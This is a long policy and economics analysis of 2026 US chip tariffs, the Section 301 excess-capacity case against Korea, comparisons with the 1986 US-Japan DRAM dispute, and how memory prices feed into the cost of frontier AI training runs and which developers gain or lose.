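President Trump imposed the January tariff under Section 232, the national-security provision of US trade law. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to logic chips (chips that compute instead of storing data) and products containing them, but only if the chips fall within one of two narrow ranges. The first is a total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500 with a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, and the second is a total processing performance between 20,800 and 21,100 with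 a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200. The tariff targets chips like Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to MLex's *US imposes 25 percent tariffs on certain semiconductor chips* (2026).

A memory chip on its own does no computing, so it falls outside both ranges. Memory mounted in a covered product is still taxed, because the 25% tariff applies to the whole product's value. Suppose a company imports a $300,000 server with eight H200s, including $60,000 of HBM and ordinary DRAM. Without an exemption, it owes $75,000, of which $15,000 is tax on memory that would have avoided the tariff if imported separately.

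Few importers have to pay, however. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research and development, start-ups, repairs, consumer and industrial products, and the public sector. It also denies importers the refund they can normally claim on goods they re-export. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States to another country, such as H200s that must be tested in America before Nvidia can sell them in China. The tariff is probably how the government collects its 25% share of those sales.

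The data-centre exemption applies only to facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. If each accelerator uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server, that is enough for more than 65,000 accelerators. A smaller cloud company would have to qualify some other way, for example as a start-up.

Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 with little or no tariff paid. Hsiao credits the data-centre exemption, but the tariff's narrow bandwidth ranges must also have helped. Nvidia's B200 has a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second, which is above both ranges, so it would enter free of the tariff even without the exemption.

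### Threats of a broader tariff

The proclamation described the January tariff as the first of two phases, with a broader chip tariff at a "significant" rate to follow once trade negotiations had ended. Companies that invested in American chip production could earn lower rates in the second phase through an "offset" programme. The Commerce Department was also to report by 1 July on the market for data-centre chips, so that the president could decide whether to change the first tariff. The report was still unpublished in late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

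Meanwhile, US officials publicly pressed the Korean companies to invest more in the United States. *Samsung, SK face new pressure to expand investment in US* (Lee, 2026) reported renewed pressure in July, shortly after both companies had announced large investments in South Korea. The tariff under discussion for memory imports was 100%. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that companies making chips in the United States would pay no tariff and others would have to pay to enter the market. He gave no rate, starting date or list of products (iNews24, 2026). By then the two governments were discussing chip investment as part of wider trade talks, according to *US chip tariffs raise stakes for Samsung, SK Hynix's US memory plans* (Wang, 2026).

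In early December, Trump raised the figure again. After a groundbreaking ceremony at the Arizona site of the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC, he said companies without American plants could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry. In *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, Lee (2026) interprets this as a threat to Samsung and SK Hynix, although Trump was speaking about companies in general.

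How much the tariffs affect Korean memory makers depends heavily on what counts as producing in the United States. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that companies which "commit" to American manufacturing would be exempt, a much easier test to meet than already making chips there. Samsung makes chips in Austin and is building a second Texas site in Taylor, but the Taylor site is a foundry, which makes chips designed by other companies, not a memory factory. SK Hynix is building an American plant that will package HBM. The government has not explained whether either investment would earn an exemption for DRAM made in Korea.

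The exemption could be very valuable. Suppose a memory chip sells for $10 abroad and the United States imposes a 25% tariff. As long as American buyers need some taxed chips, the American price of every chip rises to nearly $12.50. The Treasury collects $2.50 on each taxed chip, while an exempt maker keeps the price increase, which comes to nearly $250 million on 100 million chips. Once every maker is exempt, competition brings the price back towards $10 and the extra profit disappears, so the first company to qualify gains the most.

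Micron makes DRAM in Hiroshima, so a tariff without exemptions would tax some of its own chips. If companies investing in US plants were exempt, Micron would be well placed to qualify because of its planned New York plant, and the tariff would fall mainly on its two Korean rivals.

The threat is weaker because the tariff may end before a new fab could produce much memory. A memory fab begun in early 2027 would produce little before 2030, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. A company facing a tariff that may last two years has good reason to announce a plant and start slowly, rather than spend tens of billions of dollars to avoid it. If commitments count toward tariff relief, the policy will probably produce many announcements and little new American DRAM before 2030.

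The memory shortage also weakens US tariff pressure. Korean makers can sell their chips elsewhere, so American buyers would pay most of the tariff. In November, iNews24 quoted a Korean industry source who thought an extra chip tariff unlikely because it would raise costs for big American technology companies. The broad exemptions in January suggest that the administration is also worried about those costs.

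### The Section 301 finding against Korea

After the Supreme Court struck down Trump's country-by-country "reciprocal" tariffs in February 2026, the administration turned to Section 301, the law the United States had used against Japan in 1987. In March the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened one investigation into goods made with forced labour and another, announced in *Initiation of Section 301 Investigations* (2026), into excess manufacturing capacity. USTR could open both without a petition from an American chipmaker.

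On 25 November, in the second investigation, the USTR determined that 14 economies' practices relating to "structural excess capacity" were unreasonable and burdened American commerce (USTR 2026). The 14 include Korea, China, Japan and the European Union. The USTR also published a report on each economy, and in the one on Korea it singled out cars, petrochemicals and semiconductors.

The Korean report begins with the economy as a whole. Manufacturing averaged 28.3% of Korea's economic output from 2021 to 2025, compared with 9.9% in the United States, while private consumption was 48.5%, compared with 67.9%. The USTR argues that low pay made Korean exports more competitive and left workers with less to spend. It also objects to cheap loans from state-owned banks and to rising imports of Chinese parts.

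For chips, the report cites Korea's 2021 semiconductor strategy, its target of $200 billion in annual chip exports by 2030, and its tax breaks and support for power and water supplies. According to the report, two Korean companies have more than 70% of the world DRAM market and 51% of the flash storage market. The USTR attributes these shares to government support, according to iNews24. The official notice does not name the companies, but they are plainly Samsung and SK Hynix.

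The main example of new capacity is a planned chip cluster in southwestern Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won, about $300 billion, to build four fabs there between them. The government wants to put the cluster on the site of an air base at Gwangju after military operations move elsewhere. It has also offered faster permits and new power and water infrastructure.

The proposed excess-capacity duty is small at first. Under a trade deal of October 2025, Korea promised to invest $350 billion and the United States cut its tariff on Korean goods from 25% to 15%. The forced-labour duty already raises the total tariff on most affected Korean goods to 12.5%. The new duty would add up to 2.5 percentage points, bringing the total to the agreed ceiling of 15% (The Korea Times, *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling*, 2026). For example,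 a product with an ordinary tariff of 4% now carries a forced-labour duty of 8.5% and would carry another 2.5% for excess capacity.

The larger threat is a return to the pre-deal rate of 25%, which the USTR could propose if talks fail or if it decides that Korea has not kept its commitments. It will accept written comments until 5 January 2027 and hold hearings from 25 January, so the duty could not take effect in its final form before then.

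The 25% rate would not apply to chips under the current draft, because the USTR's notice leaves out goods covered by Section 232, including semiconductors, according to 안 (2026), a reporter for South Korea's Electronic Times. 이, 박 and 최 (2026) reported in *美 301조 관세 일단 한숨 돌린 산업계…'과잉생산'이 진짜 변수* that the July duty had the same exemption. But the only Section 232 chip tariff in force does not cover separate memory chips, so memory could lose its exemption if the final text spared only goods actually subject to a Section 232 tariff.

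### Does Korea have too much memory capacity?

The usual sign of excess capacity is a factory that stands partly idle or sells at a loss. The USTR has evidence of this for Korean petrochemicals, where some plants ran at 60–70% of capacity, but not for memory. When the USTR published its findings, SK Hynix had just reported an 80% operating margin, and customers were asking for more than twice the HBM it could make.

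The 70% market share shows that two companies dominate the industry, which gives each of them a reason to build too little, so it is not evidence of excess either. If American buyers have a complaint about Korean makers in 2026, it is that the companies supply too few conventional chips, as the consumers' lawsuit alleges.

The case against Korea concerns future supply. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told CNBC that Korea's plans were "increasing supply overseas without actually increasing consumption overseas". The worry is reasonable because memory makers often order too many fabs during a boom and open them in a slump. Four Korean fabs opening in the early 2030s could help cause the next slump, but the American plants that Washington wants would open at about the same time and add to the surplus.

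Korea's trade ministry answered that market demand and company decisions drive the investment. It said the government only builds infrastructure and strengthens companies' basic abilities (Lee, 2026, *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*). President Lee Jae Myung argued that chips are in short supply worldwide and prices are soaring (Faisal, 2026, *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout*).

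President Lee also made the ministry's case harder to defend. At the same briefing, he said, "We're past the point where we can simply leave things to companies". *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme* (Yi, 2026) reports his argument that competition between companies has become competition between nations, and that governments must provide the infrastructure.

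The budget figures support the ministry's position. Korea plans to spend 6 trillion won over four years to support the cluster, less than 1% of the 800 trillion won the companies have pledged. Samsung's chip division and SK Hynix together earned 6 trillion won about every three days in the third quarter of 2026. Tax breaks would add to the support, but companies this profitable do not need 6 trillion won to build fabs.

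The support may matter more for where the companies build. The Korean government wants a second chip centre outside the Seoul region and is offering land, power and water to attract them. If they would otherwise have built the same four fabs near Seoul, the policy only moves capacity within Korea, but if that region is running out of power and water, it allows fabs that would not otherwise exist. The published figures do not show which is true, and the USTR's claim that the government is creating capacity depends mainly on the answer.

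Critics in Korea also accuse Washington of a double standard. The Seoul newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026) points out that the United States has given its own chip industry large subsidies and tax breaks. In *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, published by CSIS in Washington, Gundermann (2026) argues that the proposed tariffs will hurt American efforts to solve global excess capacity. The United States would need other countries' help to limit Chinese overproduction, and it has just accused 14 of its largest trading partners at once.

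Korea does not plan major changes to its industrial policy. Industry minister Kim Jung-kwan said that American officials had promised to respect the 2025 deal and that keeping the 15% rate would be "more than a good result". Officials and companies met on 1 December to prepare a response (The Korea Herald, *Govt, industry discuss US tariffs targeting excess capacity*, 2026).

### Solidigm, Dalian and Indiana

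While the administration was demanding American memory plants, SK Hynix's flash-storage subsidiary, Solidigm, cancelled two in Marcy, New York, on which it had planned to spend about $45 billion. SK Hynix had wanted to expand its flash plant in Dalian, China, and use the income to help pay for the New York project, but Washington did not grant export licences for the additional American chipmaking equipment the expansion needed. In October SK Hynix also postponed Solidigm's planned American share listing, citing market volatility.

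The licences were probably not the only reason for the cancellation, because SK Hynix was earning more than $60 billion a quarter and could have paid for the New York plants without income from Dalian. The company may have judged that flash factories in New York were a poor investment without the Chinese income, or wanted to put pressure on Washington. Either way, two American goals conflicted, since limiting chipmaking in China removed part of the financing for chipmaking in the United States.

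The project SK Hynix has kept is much smaller. In August it broke ground on a $4 billion plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, which will package HBM and test new designs. Mass production should start in the second half of 2029. The plant will not make DRAM dies, so it will not reduce American dependence on foreign wafers, but it would bring a difficult step in HBM production closer to American accelerator makers.

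### The Netlist case

A private company's complaint could block memory imports before any tariff does. Netlist, a small California company that owns memory patents, asked the US International Trade Commission to stop imports of DDR5 server memory and HBM. The commission had opened an investigation by mid-July (Hsiao 2026, *As Trump pushes chips onshore, Netlist's ITC memory bid*). The case could affect Samsung's memory and the Nvidia products that contain it.

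An import ban would be much harsher than a tariff, because buyers could not get the chips even by paying more. But a patent owner usually wants royalties, and the threat of a ban helps it get them. If Samsung settled by paying Netlist 1% of its US sales, the effect on buyers would resemble a 1% tariff whose proceeds went to Netlist. The president can also veto such a ban on policy grounds, and a ban on scarce HBM would be an obvious candidate for a veto.

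### 1986 and 2026 compared

Both disputes began when one Asian country's companies made about three-quarters of the world's DRAM. The market and the American demands were very different.

| | 1986 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Glut, with the price of a 256K chip down from $31 to about $3 | Shortage, with conventional DRAM more than six times as expensive as in late 2025 |
| Share of world DRAM | Japan, about 75% | Korea, more than 70% |
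| Who started the dispute | American chipmakers, joined by the Commerce Department | The US government |
| American demand | Minimum export prices and a larger foreign share of Japan's market | Memory plants in the United States and less state support in Korea |
| Main threat | Duties on chips | Tariffs on chips and up to 25% on other Korean goods |
| Who collects the money | Japanese chipmakers | The US Treasury and any exempt chipmaker |

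In 2026 the United States is complaining about a surplus that does not exist yet, while the only American DRAM maker earns record profits. In 1986, by contrast, there was a glut when chipmakers complained of one.

Price floors would make no sense in such a market, because prices are far above any plausible minimum. But in August the administration put a 15% tariff on products made from polysilicon, the purified silicon used in chips and solar panels, under a plan that also uses minimum import prices (The Korea Times' *Trump signs proclamation imposing 15% tariff on polysilicon derivative products* (2026)). If memory prices crash in a few years, officials could copy this plan.

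US investment demands target memory makers' capacity rather than their prices. In a July letter, the industry group SEMI warned against trying to control either. The 1986 US-Japan agreement ended up controlling both, because Japan's trade ministry could not hold prices up without telling companies to produce less. American pressure in 2026 would reduce supply in a similar way only if companies cancelled fabs in Korea and nobody built replacements. If that left the world with 5% less DRAM capacity in the 2030s, and buyers had years to adjust (a price elasticity of 0.5), prices would be about 11% higher. If the companies built the same fabs in the United States instead, supply would be unchanged, but buyers would probably pay somewhat more because of higher American construction costs.

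The price floors of 1986 sent an estimated $835 million from chip buyers to foreign producers. American companies that buy chips would also pay for a tariff on Korean memory, but most of the money would stay in the United States as government revenue and extra profit for Micron.

AI companies are much better protected than American computer makers were in 1986. The computer makers had no organization of their own and took five years to get rid of the price floors. In 2026 the administration exempted large data centres from its first chip tariff on the day it took effect. A broad second tariff without that exemption would be the first measure of the year to make AI companies pay much more for memory.

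The closest similarity is how the United States applies pressure. In 1987 it taxed Japanese televisions, computers and power tools because a tax on chips would have hurt American buyers. The November proposal also leaves out chips and taxes other Korean goods, such as home appliances, which Samsung also makes. In 1987 Washington decided for itself that Japan had broken its promises, and the USTR will similarly judge whether the talks with Korea have gone well enough to keep the rate at 15%.

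## How memory prices enter the cost of a frontier training run

Memory makes up about half the cost of producing an AI accelerator. But doubling its price would add only about 12% to the cost of a typical frontier training run, because accelerators sell for roughly four times their production cost and the cost of a run also includes staff and electricity. The 12% is a middle estimate, and the increase could be as small as 3% or larger than 30%, depending on the developer and on how accelerator makers set their prices.

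### What a frontier run costs

The computing cost of a run depends on how many operations (additions and multiplications) it performs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with the formula

$$\text{cost} = \frac{N}{F \times u \times 3600} \times p.$$

Here $N$ is the number of operations, $F$ is the accelerator's peak speed in operations per second, $u$ is the share of that peak the run achieves, and $p$ is the hourly price of one accelerator. They assume that ordinary training reaches 15–35% of the peak and that an accelerator-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. Nvidia's H800 has a peak of about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so a run of $10^{26}$ operations at 25% of the peak takes about 110 million accelerator-hours. At $2.25 an hour, the run costs about $250 million.

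The price of memory is part of $p$, and its speed limits $u$. Slower memory may cost a developer more than it saves. If $u$ falls from 25% to 20%, for example, the run needs 25% more accelerator-hours.

Estimates for the most expensive runs differ widely. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) uses a database from the research group Epoch AI that puts the record cost as of July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Matsuoka puts a frontier run in 2026 at about $1.5 billion. Some of the difference may come from accounting. The lower figure includes hardware costs only for the part of the hardware's life that a run uses up, and pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates gives results about twice as high on average.

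Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found that the hardware and energy cost of frontier runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Matsuoka expects the computing in a frontier run to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. If memory prices return to normal in 2028, he expects the cost of each operation to fall 25% a year, and a run in 2030 would cost $18 billion. If the shortage lasts, the cost of each operation would fall only 10% a year, and the run would cost $38 billion, about twice as much. Developers might respond to a lasting shortage by training smaller models, which his projection does not allow for.

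*Cost Stack* gives Epoch AI's breakdown of the cost of developing a model, including experiments and salaries:

| Cost | Share |
|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | 21–30% |
| Servers and networking | 22–30% |
| Staff | 29–49% |
| Energy | 2–6% |

The first two rows are hardware, which makes up 43–60% of the total, or more if staff are left out. Matsuoka's formula for an accelerator's hourly cost multiplies its price by 1.5 to cover the server and network, and spreads the result over four years. It then adds electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour and 25 cents an hour for operations. For a $40,000 accelerator that draws 1.4 kilowatts, the hourly cost is $1.71 for hardware, $0.15 for electricity and $0.25 for operations. Hardware is 81% of the $2.11 total, which is close to the middle of the range that Denain and Wu use.

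The final run is only a small part of what a developer spends on computing. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. Final runs accounted for 12% of research computing at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its rival MiniMax. Expensive memory raises the cost of the experiments too, so it adds several times as much to a developer's whole research budget as to the final run.

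### Memory's share of an accelerator and a server

Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* adds up the cost of the parts in accelerators designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. HBM rose from 52% of that cost at the start of 2024 to 63% (range 54–73%) at the end of 2025. Spending on all parts grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of the increase to HBM.

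Matsuoka gives a lower figure, 40–50% for mid-2026. Epoch AI documents each part of its estimate, but its four categories may omit some costs of a finished product, such as assembly and testing. Half is a reasonable working figure.

Part of the rise is unrelated to the shortage. According to Ma and Patterson, the price of a gigabyte of HBM rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025. Nvidia also went from five HBM stacks on its H100 to eight on its Blackwell and Rubin accelerators. Even if the stacks had stayed the same size, these two changes would have more than doubled the memory cost of each accelerator.

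Conventional DRAM, not HBM, made AI servers more expensive in 2026. According to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026), the contract price of HBM4 did not change in the second, third or fourth quarter, while the price of server DDR5 was set to rise about 270% over the year. The price of LPDDR5X, a low-power memory that Nvidia uses in its AI servers, was set to reach three or four times its starting level. TrendForce expects HBM contract prices to rise 70–140% in 2027, so most of the increase in accelerators' memory costs would come a year after the increase for the rest of the server.

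Memory is an even larger share of the cost of ordinary servers, which have no accelerators. Shim and colleagues note that Microsoft Azure and Meta report spending more than half of total server cost on DRAM. During reinforcement learning, a model runs programs on such servers, so a training run with a lot of reinforcement learning is more exposed to DRAM prices than its accelerators alone would make it.

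SemiAnalysis estimates that memory rose from about 8% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2023 and 2024 to about 30% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026). TrendForce's estimate for 2026 is 47%, so even the current share is uncertain.

By SemiAnalysis's numbers, memory rose from 8% to 30% of the cost of a data centre. If other costs stayed the same, a data centre that used to cost $100 million would now cost $131 million, and its memory would cost $39 million instead of $8 million. But companies were also putting more memory in each machine, so higher prices caused only part of that 31% increase. Meta's estimate is much lower. It added $10 billion to its planned spending for 2026 because of higher component prices, an increase of about 8% if the $125–145 billion range it gave in July includes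 the $10 billion.

### Why half the production cost is an eighth of the price

Accelerators sell for far more than they cost to make, so a doubling of memory prices need not make them 50% more expensive, even if memory is half the production cost. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so producing what it sold cost only about a quarter of the price.

In a hypothetical example, an accelerator costs $10,000 to make, half of it for HBM, and sells for $40,000. The buyer pays $60,000 including the server and network around it, which contain another $7,000 of DRAM and flash.

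| | Memory | Total | Memory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the accelerator | $5,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| Price of the accelerator | $5,000 | $40,000 | 12.5% |
| Price of the system, counting only HBM | $5,000 | $60,000 | 8% |
| Price of the system, counting all memory | $12,000 | $60,000 | 20% |

Other estimates are higher than 20%. Castellano cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that DRAM, flash and HBM will exceed 30% of the system cost of Nvidia's AI machines by the end of 2026 and 40% during 2027. These figures are best treated as upper limits, because if "system cost" means what Nvidia pays to build the machine, memory's share of the buyer's price is much smaller.

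Companies that design their own accelerators pay less in total but are more sensitive to memory prices. Amazon buys HBM directly to reduce its costs, according to SemiAnalysis. If Amazon obtained a similar accelerator for $12,000 because it paid no margin to Nvidia, the same $5,000 of HBM would be 42% of the price. Doubling the HBM price would then make Amazon's accelerator 42% more expensive and Nvidia's 12.5% more expensive, assuming Nvidia raised its price only by the extra cost.

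### How much of the increase Nvidia passes on

Nvidia might raise its price by more than the extra cost of memory. A high margin limits the effect of memory prices on the buyer only if the seller lets the margin shrink. If the HBM in the example doubles in price, the accelerator costs $15,000 to make. Nvidia could raise its price by $5,000 to $45,000, which would reduce its margin from 75% to 67%. To keep a 75% margin, it would have to charge $60,000, an increase of $20,000.

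Nvidia absorbed most of the increase in memory prices until the end of 2026. iNews24 reports that the company could hardly raise prices on orders it had already agreed to, and that it expected its margin to fall from 74.9% to 71–72% in the following quarter. A fall to the middle of that range would be about $4.4 billion on expected sales of $130 billion, though memory may not account for all of it.

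Buyers will pay the higher cost on new orders. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia has revised its pricing for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. Fortune reported in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) that server builders had warned Microsoft, Google and Oracle of increases of more than 15% in many cases, depending on the chip generation and the amount of memory.

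A 15% price increase on the $60,000 system is $9,000. The buyer would therefore pay $1.80 for each extra dollar of memory cost if only the $5,000 of HBM doubled in price, or 75 cents if all $12,000 of memory doubled. Dollar-for-dollar pass-through is a sensible assumption, although system price increases well above 15% would point to a higher figure.

Nvidia's forecast of a 72–73% gross margin for its next fiscal year is a reason to expect a higher figure, since that margin is much nearer to the old 75% than to the 67% in the example. But 钛媒体's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%* reports that the company is also counting on new products with higher margins, so price increases need not account for the whole recovery.

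The result also depends on who sells the accelerator. SemiAnalysis says Nvidia pays much less for DRAM than cloud companies and other buyers do. Tom's Hardware describes AMD as more exposed to the shortage because it has no such discount and its accelerators generally carry more memory.

### The pass-through formula

These shares combine into a formula for the effect of memory prices on a training run:

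$$\%\Delta C = h \times m \times \theta \times \%\Delta P.$$

- $\%\Delta C$ is the percentage change in the cost of the run.
- $h$ is hardware's share of the run's cost, which is 43–60% with staff included and about 80% without.
- $m$ is memory's share of the price the buyer pays for hardware, before the change. It ranges from about 8% for HBM alone to 40% in SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2027.
- $\theta$ is pass-through, the number of dollars added to the hardware price for each extra dollar of memory cost. It is 0 if the seller absorbs the increase, 1 if it adds the exact cost, and 4 for memory in an accelerator whose maker insists on a 75% margin.
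- $\%\Delta P$ is the percentage change in the price of memory.

The formula assumes that the developer buys the same hardware as before. It uses the share $m$ from before the price change because the share rises with the price of memory. If memory is 20% of the hardware price and doubles in price, the hardware price rises by a fifth and memory becomes a third of the new total. A second doubling would then raise the hardware price by a third.

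### One cluster, four shocks

Suppose a developer buys 100,000 accelerators at $60,000 each, including servers and networking, for $6 billion. A training run occupies the cluster for about three months, or 6% of a four-year life, so its share of the hardware cost is $360 million. Staff, electricity and operations cost another $240 million. The run costs $600 million, of which hardware is 60%. Memory is 20% of the hardware price, or $72 million of the run. With full pass-through ($\theta = 1$), the effects are in the middle column:

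| Shock | Low shares (43% and 8%) | Middle shares (60% and 20%) | High shares (80% and 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% tariff on memory | +0.9% | +3% | +8% |
| 59% rise, as in 1986–88 | +2% | +7% | +19% |
| Doubling | +3% | +12% | +32% |
| Quota that leaves too few chips | The run is smaller or later | The run is smaller or later | The run is smaller or later |

The 25% tariff adds $18 million to the run, and a doubling of memory prices adds $72 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the two shares, and lower or higher pass-through would widen the range. If Nvidia kept its full 75% margin on the HBM in the example, doubling the price of HBM alone would raise the system price by $20,000, or a third, and the cost of the run by 20%.

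The tariff in the table applies only to memory. A 25% tariff on the whole machine would add 15% to the cost of the run, more than doubling memory prices would add. The January 2026 tariff taxes a covered product's full value, so its exemptions matter a lot to AI companies.

For a company that had budgeted for the usual decline in chip prices, the shock was larger than the 59% rise. By the end of 1988, a 256K chip cost 182% more than such a company could have expected. Memory that cost 182% more than budgeted would add 22% to the cost of the training run in the middle column.

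Spreading the cost of hardware over four years also understates the shocks for a developer that needs a new cluster. Doubling memory prices adds $72 million to the cost of one run, but the developer must find $1.2 billion more before it can start. The rest of that money pays for later runs, experiments and serving customers. The same calculation applies to research computing budgets, which exclude staff. If hardware is 80% of the computing cost and memory is 20% of the hardware cost, a doubling would add 16%, or about $800 million on a budget like OpenAI's in 2024. Only about $80 million of that would go on final runs.

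Suppose a quota instead prevents the developer from getting more than 75,000 accelerators at the old price. The run needs the same number of accelerator-hours, so it takes four months instead of three. The hardware still costs $360 million, so the formula gives zero despite the delay.

### Owned, rented and contracted hardware

The table applies to developers that buy their clusters at current prices. Many do not, and for them the timing of the price increase matters more than its size.

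A developer that already owns its accelerators pays higher memory prices only when it replaces or expands its cluster. At the hourly costs above, its next run costs about $0.40 per accelerator-hour for electricity and operations, instead of $2.11. But the developer could have rented the machines to someone else, so if market rents rise by 20%, it gives up 20% more income by training its own model.

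A developer that rents pays the market price, which can change by far more than the cost of memory. According to *Cost Stack*, the rent for an H100 fell from $8 an hour in early 2024 to about $1.50 in late 2025 as cloud companies added capacity. Rents rose in 2026. Amazon Web Services raised its GPU prices by 20%, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15% from early*. If rent makes up 70% of a run's cost, a 20% increase adds 14%, more than a doubling of memory prices adds in the middle column. Because of the shortage, renters can also pay more for accelerators whose memory was bought cheaply years ago.

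A long contract at a fixed price delays the effect of higher memory prices on the buyer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion by late October. To the extent that Anthropic's contracts fix the price, higher memory prices will raise its costs only when it signs new ones. Until then, the supplier bears the increase, as Nvidia did on its agreed orders.

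A multiyear contract protects a customer against falling prices no better than owning the machine does. Stevens (2026) reports in *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* that AI is forcing customers into multiyear commitments for GPUs. A customer that signs when prices are at their peak keeps paying a high rent after memory becomes cheaper. The source for Stevens's report is an executive at Archera, which helps customers manage the risk of such commitments and benefits if they worry about it.

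### Too few chips, or chips that come late

A memory shortage usually raises prices and limits how many chips developers can get, but the two have different effects. If memory costs more, a developer can still train the same model by spending more. If there is not enough memory for every developer, spending more cannot supply them all, and some have to train smaller models or wait.

A memory shortage can stop production worth many times more than the missing memory. In the example, a $60,000 system can't be built without $5,000 of HBM for its accelerator. A buyer would rather pay several times the normal HBM price than lose the system, so the price is a poor measure of the damage the shortage does.

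Less HBM means fewer accelerators only if HBM runs out first, as it did for some of Huawei's output in late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* names two other bottlenecks in AI chip production, advanced logic wafers and advanced packaging, and all three have been in tight supply since 2023. Losing 10% of the HBM reduces accelerator output by 10% if HBM is the scarcest of the three, but has no effect if there is enough HBM to spare.

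The International Energy Agency, which Patel and Singh cite, also expects the HBM shortage to last through at least the end of 2027. TrendForce expects the combined supply of HBM and server DRAM to grow 27% in 2027, while Matsuoka puts the growth in computing used for frontier runs at 2.5-fold a year. Faster processors can make up some of the difference. To make up the rest, developers must put a larger share of the world's memory into their biggest runs, which leaves less for everyone else.

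A delay can easily cost a developer more than a price increase. Frontier spending has grown 2.4-fold a year, so a 12% increase in cost equals about seven weeks of normal growth, and a three-month delay equals a 24% increase. Anthropic's sales averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. If a new model raised a company's sales by a tenth from that level, each month of delay would cost about $270 million in sales, before subtracting the cost of serving those customers. Doubling memory prices adds $72 million to the cost of the run in the example.

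This comparison assumes that rivals are not delayed too. If every developer waits three months for the same memory, none falls behind the others, and the main losses are delayed products and idle buildings. A delay hurts a developer most when its rivals have reserved their memory and it has not.

Tariffs also affect where developers build. The cluster in the example contains $1.2 billion of memory, so a 25% US tariff on memory would cost $300 million, and a tariff on the whole machine would cost $1.5 billion. A developer can avoid either tariff by putting the cluster in another country and using it from the United States. This would save money if the extra construction, electricity and delay abroad cost less than the tariff. A tariff on only separate memory chips might move just the assembly of servers abroad, because finished servers would be exempt.

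Moving abroad would not help with a worldwide shortage. A cluster in Canada needs as many HBM stacks as one in Texas.

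## Which AI developers gain and lose when memory is expensive

Expensive memory favours developers that already own accelerators over those that must buy or rent them at current prices. It probably makes frontier AI somewhat more concentrated, but the largest developers were pulling ahead before memory prices rose, and most of their advantage comes from having more money.

### Who owns AI computing and who uses it

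Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed). Google alone had about 25%, mostly in its own TPU chips. Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad.

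The developers of the leading models use less than these companies own, and some own almost none of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
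| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The five add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running by then. The intervals are wide because developers rarely disclose their chips, so Epoch AI infers the numbers from electric power and spending.

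Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15–20% of the world's operating AI computing capacity. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If two companies with a 20% share kept growing that much faster than the world's stock, they would have 40% after about two and a half years.

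OpenAI was already gaining share in 2024, when memory prices were normal, so the shortage did not start this trend. The estimates end three months into the shortage, which is too early to tell whether it has sped the trend up.

### The cost of a petabyte of memory traffic

Matsuoka's scenario paper of July 2026 gives the most detailed argument that expensive memory protects the leaders. Matsuoka calls a company an incumbent if it has already paid for its accelerators, and an entrant if it must buy them at current prices.

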